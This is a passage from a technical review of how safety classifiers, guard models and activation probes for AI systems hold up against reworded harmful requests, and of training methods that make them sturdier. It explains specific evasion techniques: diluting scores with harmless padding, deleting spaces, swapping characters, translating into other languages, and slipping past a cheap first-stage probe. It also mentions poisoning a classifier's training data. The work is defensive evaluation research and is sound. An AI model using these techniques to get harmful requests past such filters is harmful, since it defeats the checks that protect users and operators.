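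An F1 score can also stay high when a filter flags most harmless texts. On one of the unfamiliar forms, Sangfor's original filter scored 84, close to its average of 85 on the public benchmarks. It caught 97 percent of the harmful texts but also flagged 67 percent of the harmless ones. On the gambling set, it made the opposite error and caught only 43 percent of the harmful texts. The two problems need different remedies, and an operator could not tell from the F1 scores which one to use.

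Demirkiran and Ernstberger found much smaller effects for guards that judge an AI agent's actions. When they reworded the user's instruction in English, no general-purpose guard changed more than 1.4 percent of its verdicts beyond the placebo rate, and the maximum for guards built specifically for agents was 3.5 percent. But most of what these guards read kept its familiar form, which would not be true for an input filter.

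Translating the instruction had larger effects. When the instruction was in Amharic, the share of unsafe actions caught by one guard with 9 billion parameters fell by 7.4 percentage points. Statistically significant drops in the share caught occurred only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The larger open guards that got noticeably worse did so by blocking more safe actions. Testing a filter only in English would miss both problems.

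### Scores that belong to the whole system

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate of unsafe answers across 31 models rose from 3.84 percent to about 55 percent after requests were rewritten in literary styles. The study measured the models' own answers and did not test a separate filter. A filter in front of the same models might have caught more or fewer of the rewritten requests than the models refused.

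The figures also don't isolate the effect of style. The rewrites hide the goal of the request and give the model an extra task, and the benchmark has no neutral paraphrases that hide nothing, so style may account for most of the 51-point increase or for little of it. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, with people deciding the uncertain cases, and style can affect such judges too.

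Results for a model with a filter in front of it are just as hard to interpret, because either the filter or the model may have stopped a request. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that the filter's share of a system's refusals could be any of those three figures, depending on what the filter was given to read. A tester can measure this share by recording the filter's verdicts separately from the model's refusals.

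### Why a fixed test gives an upper bound

In all of these evaluations, the testers prepared the texts in advance, without regard to how a particular filter would respond. A filter's score on such a set is an upper bound on how well it would do against someone who adapts, because that person can try every rewrite in the set and, if those fail, try others.

To put this more exactly, let T(x) be the test's rewrites of a request x, and let R(x) be all the rewrites that the specification permits. If T(x) is part of R(x), a filter that catches everything in R(x) must also catch everything in T(x). Therefore

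share of requests caught in every version in R ≤ share caught in every version in T.

The bound depends on the checks described earlier. If the test counts rewrites that lost their meaning as misses, the measured score may be too low to be a bound. The bound also doesn't apply to a person with fewer resources than the tester, such as a user who makes only one clumsy attempt.

The tester also can't tell from this score how much lower the true figure is. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of requests when the tester rewrites each one once, and a determined user can try 20 rewrites. The filter will block all 20 rewrites for 90 percent of requests if it misses the same tenth of requests however they are worded, but for only 12 percent if each rewrite has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through.

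On the same five essayists, Mutant-X's guided search lowered the accuracy of a random forest authorship classifier by more than twice as much as fixed rules did. A tester who had tried only the fixed rules would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

Authorship research made this mistake twice. At first, researchers tested classifiers only on writing whose style no one had tried to disguise, such as Hamilton's and Madison's Federalist Papers. Kacmarcik and Gamon's work on disguising those papers came 43 years after Mosteller and Wallace's study of them. Then the developers of obfuscators tested their programs on classifiers that took no account of obfuscation, which is partly why the programs looked strong. Zhai and colleagues later tested them against classifiers trained on obfuscated text.

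Developers of harm filters are now learning the first of these lessons. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues against calling a defense robust if it has been tested only on fixed sets. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defenses with low failure rates on a fixed benchmark, including one filter, failed in up to 50 percent of a set of vulnerable cases once testers adapted their attacks.

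A score measured once goes out of date even without a determined adversary. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector trained on one month of data and then left unchanged eventually became ineffective as users' methods changed. Sangfor had to add 15 new kinds of threat to its filter between April and June 2026.

A fixed test set is still the best way to compare two versions of a filter, because both are tested on the same texts. It can also show that a filter is fragile, though not that it is robust. No adaptive test is needed to show fragility if the filter misses many faithful rewrites that a tester prepared without checking them against the filter.

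## Choosing what the classifier reads

When a fixed test shows that a filter is fragile, the cause is often its features, the properties of a text that it uses. Every choice of features leaves something out. For example, a classifier that counts whole words has no information about how similar two spellings are, and one that counts function words has almost none about the subject. Rewriting evades a classifier when it changes the features but keeps what a human reader needs, so a builder who knows the features can often predict which edits will work.

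### Seven hate-speech classifiers

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues showed this for hate speech in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), several years before guard models appeared. They rebuilt seven classifiers from earlier papers. Two counted runs of one to five characters in Wikipedia comments. The other five used whole words from tweets. One of these counted runs of up to three words, and the other four were neural networks that turn each word into a vector.

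The choice of features hardly mattered on ordinary tests. Gröndahl and colleagues trained four of the designs, two that read characters and two that read words, on each of four datasets. The best and worst F1 scores on any one dataset differed by at most 0.07.

They then had a program edit the hateful texts in three ways, with two versions of each. It changed words by swapping letters or replacing them with digits, changed word boundaries by adding or removing spaces, or added 10 to 50 harmless words to the original text. The added words were either common English words or words typical of the non-hateful training texts. The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class. Networks A, B and C share a design but were trained on different tweets.

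| Classifier | Unedited | Letters swapped | Digits | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, regression | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Characters, network | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Words, network A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Words, network B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
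| Words, network C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Words, network D | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Words, regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Every word-based classifier scored 0.01 or less after at least one of the edits, while no character-based classifier scored below 0.47. But a score of 0.47 is worse than it looks, because only the hateful texts were edited. The number of false alarms stayed the same, so the whole drop came from hateful texts that the classifier now missed. If a classifier had been catching 75 percent of hateful texts, and 75 percent of its alarms were correct, a fall from 0.75 to 0.47 would mean that it now catches about 38 percent.

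The word-based classifiers failed because they have a fixed vocabulary and treat every word outside it as the same unknown word. A comment without spaces is one unknown word, so every such comment gets the same label. Counting short sequences of characters preserves part of the evidence. If someone misspells "kitchen" as "kitchan", three of its five three-letter sequences stay the same.

The experiment had no human participants, so it did not measure how easily people could read the edited texts. Gröndahl and colleagues also did not edit any harmless comments, so we don't know how many the classifiers would have flagged after editing. Retraining on edited examples recovered much of the loss, except when word-based classifiers were given text without spaces.

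### Why harmless words hide harmful ones

Adding words hurt both kinds of classifier because of how they combine evidence. Suppose a classifier gives each word a weight, averages the weights over the text and flags any text that scores above 0.3. A ten-word insult has two words with a weight of 4 and eight with a weight of 0, so it scores 8/10, or 0.8. Adding 20 words of weight 0 lowers the score to 8/30, or 0.27, so the text passes even though it still contains the whole insult. Words typical of harmless text have negative weights, so adding them lowers the score faster.

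Averaging makes more sense for authorship. Hamilton's habits run through the whole of a paper he wrote, so a longer paper gives a better estimate of how often he used "upon". But a single threatening sentence makes a message threatening, however friendly the rest of it is. Gröndahl and colleagues describe the flaw as deciding by "prevalence instead of presence". (Added text does matter when it changes the meaning, for example when a writer quotes an insult and then condemns it.)

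Even in authorship research, averaging can waste evidence. *Authorship identification under domain shift* describes an experiment in which researchers trained the same language model on the same data with two scoring methods. One averaged the model's output over each text, and the other compared texts piece by piece. The top 20 results included 12 percent of the correct matches with averaging and 50 percent with piecewise comparison.

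One word-based classifier in the table, the regression, performed almost as well after harmless words were added. It had a separate class for tweets that were offensive but not hateful, and these made up about three-quarters of its training data. Everyday words are not typical of offensive tweets, so adding them to a hateful tweet did little to move it into that class. Padding may therefore work less well against a harm classifier whose harmless training examples share the vocabulary of the harmful ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

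Another remedy is to score short passages and keep the highest score. In the invented example, the ten-word insult still scores 0.8 after the padding. But every passage adds another chance of a false alarm. If each one had an independent 0.1 percent chance, a harmless text with 1,000 passages would set off an alarm 63 percent of the time. A builder who takes the maximum needs to set the threshold using texts as long as the ones users will send.

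### Familiar data, and what became of Perspective

The hate-speech classifiers did well only on data like their training data. The six that sorted texts into two classes had F1 scores, averaged over both classes, of 0.70 to 0.86 on new texts from their own dataset. On the other three datasets they scored 0.11 to 0.51. Some of this gap comes from differences in what the labels mean, since one dataset marks personal attacks and another marks racist and sexist tweets.

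Gröndahl and colleagues also gave five of the classifiers tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Four labeled most of them hateful. The fifth labeled 89 percent correctly, but it did so because it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text, and more than 40 percent of the words in a typical tweet were outside its vocabulary.

They also tested Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. Combining two edits lowered its scores for nine abusive comments from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37. Google labeled scores below 0.40 "unlikely to be considered toxic". The result shows that the combined edits can work, but nine comments are too few to show how often. Perspective also overreacted to single words. Adding a swear word to "You are great" raised the score from 0.03 to 0.82.

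Google later introduced a model with no fixed vocabulary. It reads a comment as bytes and learns how to group them (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022, *A New Generation of Perspective API*). On English comments with altered characters, it outperformed the older Perspective and two other models at every level of alteration, though its performance also declined as the alterations increased. Google launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages and kept the existing ones, including English, on the older models.

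Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will close the service on December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to more capable AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

### Separating style from subject

Authorship researchers have also tried richer features, but disguise has lowered accuracy with all of them. Kacmarcik and Gamon defeated function-word counts, Mutant-X defeated a feature set that includes character runs, and StyleRemix weakened fine-tuned language models. More training data may make the problem worse. *Authorship identification under domain shift* reports a test of embeddings that a network learned for recognizing authors. The score was the average of 1/r, where r is the true author's place in the ranking. Paraphrasing lowered this score by 0.17 when the network had trained on 100,000 authors and by 0.26 when it had trained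 on five million.

These embeddings also absorb topic, because each person tends to keep writing about the same things. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, addressed this through their choice of training examples. Each example contains three Reddit posts, two by one author and one by a stranger, and the network learns to place the two by the same author closer together. If the stranger's post comes from an unrelated discussion, the network can usually match the author's posts by topic. Wegmann and colleagues took the stranger's post from the same conversation as one of the author's posts, which makes topic far less useful.

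The measure was AUC, the probability that a pair of posts by one author scores higher than a pair by two authors. A network trained with randomly chosen different-author pairs had an AUC of 0.79 when tested on random pairs, but only 0.58 when the different-author pairs came from the same conversation. A network trained with different-author pairs from the same conversation had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.69 on those two tests. Its apparent accuracy on random pairs was lower, but it depended much less on topic.

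A harder test gives the network a sentence and two candidates, one with the same style but different content and the other with the same content but a different style. Before this training, the network chose the candidate with the same style 5 percent of the time. The best version trained on same-conversation examples chose it 42 percent of the time, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. So this training only partly separates style from content.

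Later work has not settled whether style can be fully separated from content. *Authorship identification under domain shift* describes a recent benchmark on which no model was good at both finding authors and ignoring content. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) uses different architectures for style and content because a single network usually mixes them. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls the separation an open question, and *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) says it "may be beyond reach".

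The clearest success comes from Liu and colleagues' work with Bible translations. According to the survey, a classifier trained on data where content predicted the style label fell from 94.9 percent accuracy to 55.3 percent when tested on data where content didn't. A classifier trained on data where content didn't predict the label scored 87.4 and 86.7 percent on the same two tests.

### Meaning without style

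A harm classifier needs a representation that keeps the meaning of a text and drops its style, the reverse of what an authorship classifier needs. The same kind of training example would work with the roles of style and meaning exchanged. Training would place a harmful request close to the same request in another style, and far from a harmless request in the original style.

*HaloGuard 1.0* goes part of the way. Its matched pairs share topic and vocabulary and differ in intent, so those surface features can't give the answer away. Its developers treat language in the same way: each of the 46 languages appears in both harmful and harmless examples. The principle applies to any style s. What the style alone contributes to the verdict is

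log [ P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless) ]

which is zero if the style is equally common in both classes. If 3 percent of the harmful examples and 3 percent of the harmless ones are in verse, a classifier gains nothing by treating verse as a sign of either.

Balanced data remove a false clue, but they don't guarantee that the classifier will recognize a harmful request in verse. HaloGuard 1.0 is an ordinary guard model, and nothing in its design removes style from its internal representation. It may not need much removed, because the general-purpose language model that Wegmann and colleagues started with matched sentences by content rather than style 95 percent of the time without any special training. That result is less impressive given that the sentences with the same content also shared many words.

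### Fine-tuned guard models

A fine-tuned guard model reads the request as a sequence of word pieces, and some guards also read the answer. The model splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces instead of treating them as unknown, which probably explains why it doesn't collapse as the 2018 classifiers did. The same weakness remains in a milder form, as the Russian tests by Oblakov and colleagues showed.

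The drawback is an extra model run for every request. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 27 milliseconds per decision for a guard with 1 billion parameters and 57 for one with 8 billion.

Some guards are more sensitive to style than others. The unfamiliar forms that Ming and colleagues collected lowered the guards' average score but not Qwen3Guard-8B's. Being a language model doesn't guarantee that a guard is robust, so a builder has to test the particular guard.

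### Models that reason from a written policy

Another kind of classifier reads a written safety policy along with the text. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the smaller version the policy, the user's prompt and the system's answer, and the model writes out its reasoning before its verdict. An operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

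Writing out the reasoning takes time. RealGuard, which reasons internally, was 12.6 to 15.7 times as fast as GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning out. At those ratios, GuardReasoner needs between a third and nine-tenths of a second per decision.

A model that reasons about a request may still be misled by its wording. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard on three levels of instructions to a household robot in which the harm follows from the context. The model flagged nothing at the middle level, where one instruction mentions that the hot stove will burn the cat's paws. Across all three levels, it missed 69 percent of the harmful cases under one policy and 74 percent under another.

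These tests vary how openly an instruction states the harm, and provide little evidence about style. The policies may also have contributed to the poor results, since the researchers modeled them on the categories of two guards for chat systems. *ConsisGuard* (2026) warns that a reasoning guard can fail where its policy is incomplete or ambiguous.

Related models gave mixed results on style. Paraphrase had little effect beyond the placebo on gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI, but sensational rewriting misled the language models that Singh and colleagues tested. Setting a threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard is also difficult in practice, because its scores cluster so close to 1 that the robot researchers' threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Some verdicts changed from run to run, so the researchers ran each instruction three times and took the majority verdict.

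### Probes on internal activations

A probe doesn't process the text itself. It is a small classifier that uses the activations of the AI system it protects, the numbers that the system computes anyway as it processes a request. The simplest probe is linear. If xⱼ is the list of activations at word piece j, w a list of learned weights and n the length of the request, then

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

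This has the same form as Mosteller and Wallace's score, with activations in place of word rates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Because the formula averages over positions, padding can dilute the score. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and they used the remedy described above. One of their designs takes the highest-scoring position instead of the mean. Another averages over windows of ten word pieces and keeps the highest average, so that one odd word piece has less influence.

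The evidence suggests that probes rely on wording more than guard models do. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models. The probes were always more than 98 percent accurate on new texts from familiar datasets, but they caught only 0 to 43 percent of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar sets. A simple classifier that only counted words and short runs of words did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, so doing well on that data did not require any grasp of meaning.

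The researchers then directly tested what the probes had learned. They had the language model GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these texts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the texts to remove the original phrasing, that rose to 83 to 100 percent. The probes had largely learned to detect how the requests in the harmful datasets were phrased.

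Activations may still contain information about harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, which makes it easy for a probe to tell them apart by phrasing. A probe trained on matched pairs might rely less on phrasing. Kramár and colleagues found that good generalization required both a suitable design and varied training data, but their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

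Because probes take so little compute, developers use them as a first stage and send only some requests to a language model. In the version Kramár and colleagues tested, a request with a very low probe score passes, one with a very high score counts as an attack, and the language model decides the rest. The language model handled about 8 percent of requests, and the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error are wide. Anthropic's 2026 successor to the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* also starts with a probe. This newer system uses a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that reads both request and answer, and it flags 0.05 percent of real traffic.

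This saving can make the system more vulnerable to rewriting. A request that the probe passes never reaches the language model, so the combined system misses every harmful request that the probe scores below its lower threshold. If a change of style pushes a harmful request below that threshold, a better second stage won't catch it. The builder should test the first stage by itself on the stylistic rewrites and neutral paraphrases, and use those results to set its lower threshold.

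## Training on rewritten examples

A builder can also keep a classifier's features and change its training texts. Adversarial training adds rewritten examples to the training data with their correct labels, so that the classifier learns to label different wordings of the same thing alike. No other defense has a better record in authorship research. But most of the benefit comes from training on the same kind of rewriting that is later used against the classifier, which a builder rarely knows in advance.

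### Fifteen bloggers and two obfuscators

Zhai and colleagues took 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers, 80 for training and 20 for testing. They rewrote the posts with DS-PAN, which applies fixed rules, and with Mutant-X, which searches for word changes that fool a classifier. They trained a random forest with the Writeprints-Static features on five mixtures of posts. Random guessing would identify the right blogger 6.7 percent of the time.

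The table gives the percentage of test posts that each version attributed correctly. The figures in parentheses are the share of the lost accuracy that the training recovered:

share recovered = (accuracy after training on rewrites − accuracy before) / (accuracy on original posts − accuracy before)

For DS-PAN, for example, this is (68.6 − 50.7) / (76.7 − 50.7), or 69 percent.

| Training posts | Test: original | Test: DS-PAN | Test: Mutant-X |
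|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| DS-PAN | 57.3 | 68.6 (69%) | 57.3 (40%) |
| Mutant-X | 72.0 | 48.5 (−8%) | 75.7 (97%) |
| DS-PAN and Mutant-X | 68.3 | 63.9 (51%) | 69.0 (76%) |
| All three | 66.3 | 61.2 (40%) | 68.8 (76%) |

Training on an obfuscator's own output recovered nearly all of the loss for Mutant-X and about two-thirds for DS-PAN. Zhai and colleagues think DS-PAN remained harder because it makes more and larger changes.

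Training was much less useful when the test posts came from a different obfuscator. A classifier trained on Mutant-X's output did no better on DS-PAN's than one that had never seen a rewritten post. It did slightly worse, but the difference is about seven posts out of 300 and may be chance. Zhai and colleagues average the two mismatched results, 57.3 and 48.5 percent, and conclude that training on obfuscated posts tends always to help, because the average of 52.9 is higher than the untrained average of 47.5. But the whole gain came from the other case, where the classifier was trained on DS-PAN's output and tested on Mutant-X's.

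Even that gain may have little to do with learning about rewriting. The classifier trained on DS-PAN's output was right 57.3 percent of the time on both the original posts and Mutant-X's rewritten versions, so Mutant-X's changes did not lower its overall accuracy. Mutant-X had tuned those changes to fool a random forest trained on original posts, and its developers had found that such changes rarely work on a different classifier, so retraining on almost any data might have recovered part of the lost accuracy.

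The 97 percent figure is open to the same doubt, because Zhai and colleagues tested every version on the same rewritten posts and did not repeat Mutant-X's search against the retrained classifier. A builder who retrains a harm filter and then tests it only on the old evasions will probably overestimate the improvement too.

Training on all three kinds of post lowered accuracy on original posts by 10.4 points. Part of this drop may be due to having fewer original posts in the training set. Zhai and colleagues kept the set at 1,200 posts and drew equally from each source, so this version was trained on about 400 original posts, a third as many as the first version. Adding rewrites without removing any originals might reduce accuracy less.

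The averages also hide large differences between authors. On DS-PAN's posts, the classifier recognized one blogger every time, even without special training, and another at most 35 percent of the time, even with the best training. A harm filter's categories could differ just as much, so a builder should calculate the share recovered for each one. The overall figure can be good even if the training did nothing for one category.

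### Training for consistency

Adversarial training needs a correct label for every rewrite, but consistency training doesn't. It takes several wordings of one text and trains the model to give them all the same score. Pinneri and Louizos tried this on six guard models. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, to paraphrase an AI system's answers to prompts about social groups, and then to discard any paraphrase that had changed the meaning. If the guard gives the n wordings of an answer safety scores p₁ to pₙ, training minimizes

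L = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

where t is a shared target calculated from the scores themselves.

Setting t to the average score can train the guard to miss harmful texts. Suppose five wordings of a harmful answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, and any score of 0.5 or more counts as safe. The guard then flags three of the five as harmful. The average is 0.52, so training would push all five scores towards 0.52, which counts as safe.

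In the experiments, averaging raised safety scores throughout. Some models no longer gave any text a confidently unsafe score, and average accuracy on a labeled benchmark fell. Flip rates were very low, but any guard that calls nearly everything safe will have a low flip rate. Using the median had much the same result.

Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target according to the shape of the distribution. They convert each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and measure the skew with a formula based on the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃:

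skew = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

If the skew is positive, the guard scores a few wordings as much safer than the rest, and the target is a low score, such as the 25th percentile. If the skew is negative, the target is a high score, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is near the 40th percentile, a slightly cautious choice. In the example, the skew is 0.85 and the target is 0.25, so training lowers the two high scores.

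Consistency training can spread a correct verdict to other wordings, but this rule follows the majority of the scores, and the majority can be wrong. If the five scores were 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the target would be 0.75, and the guard would learn to score the first two wordings as safe too. If the answer is harmful, those two low scores were the correct ones. And if the guard scores a harmful answer at 0.95 in every wording, the loss is close to zero, so training changes almost nothing and the error remains.

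### What consistency training achieved

The table shows each guard's results, in percentages, before and after training with the skew-aware target. The two columns on unseen styles come from a separate test in which Pinneri and Louizos had the answers rewritten in four styles absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk.

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Unseen styles: flips among texts first scored unsafe | Unseen styles: flips among texts first scored safe | Benchmark accuracy |
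|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 58.3 → 37.0 | 6.5 → 10.0 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 84.9 → 27.3 | 13.3 → 17.0 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 20.0 → 16.7 | 18.9 → 26.9 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 27.3 → 16.7 | 49.4 → 30.3 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 42.3 → 18.2 | 9.7 → 4.0 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
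| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 54.6 → 25.0 | 11.5 → 10.2 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

On ordinary paraphrases, the flip rate fell by an average of 58 percent, and accuracy rose for five of the six guards. The smaller ShieldGemma ended with the lowest flip rate, but its accuracy did not improve much and was only 49 percent, about chance.

On the unseen styles, flips among texts that the guard had first scored as confidently unsafe, which matter most for evasion, fell for all six models. Among texts first scored as confidently safe, flips fell for three models and rose for the other three. Some of these new flips may be correct, because the guard's first score could have been wrong, but a harmless answer in pirate talk may now be more likely to be flagged as unsafe.

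The same test suggests that training on plain paraphrases prepares a classifier poorly for text rewritten in a distinctive style. Before training, plain paraphrases flipped fewer than 1 percent of the confidently safe texts in every model, while the unseen styles flipped between 6 and 49 percent. After training on plain paraphrases, the unseen styles still flipped between 4 and 30 percent.

All these rates are less reliable than they look. The "average flip rate" is an unweighted mean of the rates for three groups of texts, those first scored as confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. For the larger Llama Guard, the three rates are 50, 83.3 and 0.25 percent, so their mean of 44.5 percent isn't the share of all texts that flipped. Some groups also seem very small. One guard's rate of 35.71 percent looks like 5 texts out of 14, and another's rate of 53.12 percent looks like 17 out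 of 32.

The groups are based on scores, so training also changes which texts are in each group, and the figures before and after describe different sets of texts. In the same paper, temperature scaling lowered the flip rate in ShieldGemma's ambiguous group from 50 percent to 3, presumably by moving many stable texts into that group. It can't have created or removed any flips, because it divides every log-odds value by a constant, which can't move a score across 0.5. A builder who repeats the experiment should group the texts once, by the guard's scores before training, and keep those groups throughout.

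Another weakness is that the paraphrases may not preserve meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, only 64 percent had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5, although 94 percent had at least 3. Raising the judge's confidence threshold made it more precise, but it then rejected most of the genuine paraphrases. One accepted pair was "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access". The untrained guard scored them 0.21 and 0.90, where lower means less safe, and the trained guard scored them 0.12 and 0.44. Training made the labels agree, but the guard now flagged the second sentence, which sounds like routine security advice.

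The study also covers only rewritten answers. An answer's content is usually explicit, while a rewritten request can be indirect, so the same training may work less well for an input filter.

### Generating training data from a policy

A builder who has few real examples of rewriting can generate training texts. HaloGuard 1.0's developers generated 1.26 million prompts from a written policy divided into 2,940 subcategories. Language models tend to write tidy, uniform prompts, and a classifier trained on these may learn the generator's quirks, so the developers modeled the prompts on the length, tone and vocabulary of real ones. Within each subcategory, they also varied how the writer asks, how much detail the writer wants and the format of the request. They could then count the examples of each combination and generate more where there were too few.

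They disguised harmful and harmless prompts in the same ways, just as they translated both kinds into other languages. They did this because an earlier version, for which they had translated only the harmful prompts, flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

Balancing the labels has not solved the problem in every language. In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 22 percent of harmless prompts in English, 69 percent in the Indic group and 63 percent in the Southeast Asian group. The developers attribute the higher rates to thin coverage of harmful requests in those languages, partly because the models used for translation refused to translate some of them.

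The developers also had trouble checking the translations. In a trial with Amharic, they used a language model to verify that harmful requests had kept their intent. It rejected 29 of 30 translations, though a manual review found them accurate. If the developers had trusted the model, they would have discarded nearly all of their harmful Amharic examples.

The smaller HaloGuard model averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, against 87.0 for the best of the other open guards in the comparison. The developers did not train a version without the variety of styles, so its contribution to this result is unknown. The model's two largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. The developers had modeled some of the training prompts on the training portions of both collections, so familiar wording may have helped. However, the model trailed several rivals on Aegis, which the developers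 had also used.

### Retraining after an evasion

Some rewritten text will still get through, and the operator can then retrain the filter on what it missed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this requires. They started with one successful example of each of six known evasion methods. A language model tried up to 1,000 times to write variations on each example. The researchers then trained Llama Guard 2 on the results and ordinary harmless queries, and adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

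Further attempts with the same six methods succeeded 99.6 percent less often than before. Attempts with altered versions of the methods, which the guard had not seen, succeeded 93.6 percent less often. When the guard trained on the full set of generated variations, 1.3 percent of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12 percent when it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples.

Peng and colleagues also tried a defense that takes less computation, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the observed examples. It worked nearly as well against the methods in those examples but much less well against the altered versions, so a builder who tested only the methods used in training could easily have chosen it.

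The results have limits, most of which Peng and colleagues point out. The harmless queries in training came from the same collection as those in the test, so the guard may refuse other harmless queries more often. Nobody adjusted the altered versions in response to the retrained guard. The approach also depends on the operator noticing evasions, usually after the system has answered. That may be acceptable if each answer does little harm, but not if a single answer could do great harm.

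Training probably carries over to rewriting methods very similar to the one it used, and much less to other methods. That would explain the apparent conflict between the 93.6 percent result and Zhai and colleagues' finding that training on Mutant-X did not help against DS-PAN. An altered version of a known method still resembles the original, whereas DS-PAN and Mutant-X have little in common.

Results from Sangfor's production filter fit this explanation. Ming and colleagues retrained the filter six times in 2026, each time on one new threat, and tested every version on all six. On one of the threats, a form of rewriting that uses mathematical notation, the filter's F1 score rose from 58 to 69 over five rounds of training on other threats, then to 97 after the sixth round, which included the form itself. The last round also raised the score from 77 to 92 on a separate test set that the researchers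 rebuilt from another group's published work on the same form, so the filter had learned more than the habits of Sangfor's own customers.

The filter could still detect forms it had learned in earlier rounds. Ming and colleagues started every round from the same base model and trained it on all the threats so far, and the score for the first threat was still 96 five rounds later. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand.

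Some forms are harder to learn than others. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a guard needed only two updates to reach its best performance against evasions that follow a fixed template. It learned more slowly when the request was encoded or in Zulu, and it often leveled off at a lower success rate. Its median F1 score on familiar prompts was still 85 percent after the updates. Sangfor's automatic process failed to resolve only one threat, which was also in a language with little training data. The models generating the examples wrote that language poorly.

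Retraining can keep pace only if users' methods change slowly enough. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that methods that work for many different requests do change slowly, and that a detector could keep up by continually retraining on its own labels. Anyone who supplies examples can influence what the classifier learns. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that a small share of malicious examples can corrupt the classifier, so an operator has to vet submitted examples. At Sangfor, a person confirms each new threat before retraining begins.

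Instead of waiting for users, a builder can produce new evasions in every round. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, generate rewrites that the current guard mislabels, train on them, and then generate more for the retrained guard. This supplies the renewed search that was missing from the experiment with the bloggers. For an original text x with label y and a rewrite x′, they minimize

loss = error(x′, y) + λ · error(x, y)

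and set λ to 1, which gives the original wording as much weight as the rewrite. The second term is there to prevent the kind of loss on original text that Zhai and colleagues saw. Qi and colleagues rewrite harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Their guard caught an average of 95 percent of harmful items on nine benchmarks and passed nearly all the items in six harmless sets.

### Which styles to include

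The evidence favors training on many styles of rewriting over training on many examples of a few styles. A builder can begin with every kind of rewriting that the specification permits, add those that appear in real traffic, and use more than one language model to produce each style so that the classifier doesn't learn only one model's version. Plain paraphrases belong in the mixture but are not enough by themselves.

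The training data also needs harmless examples in each style, including some on sensitive subjects. Sangfor's original filter blocked two-thirds of the harmless requests in one form of role-play. After training on harmful and harmless examples of that form, it blocked 1.7 percent of the harmless requests and caught as many harmful ones as before.

Ming and colleagues usually train their filter on all the difficult texts, which are those it misclassified or classified with low confidence, plus some easy ones. They take more of the easy texts from whichever label the filter already classifies well. This mixture did about as well as the full set of 4,000 examples while using only 2,200 to 2,700 of them. When they trained on only the difficult texts, in a test on two threats, F1 scores were about 9 points lower than with the mixture.

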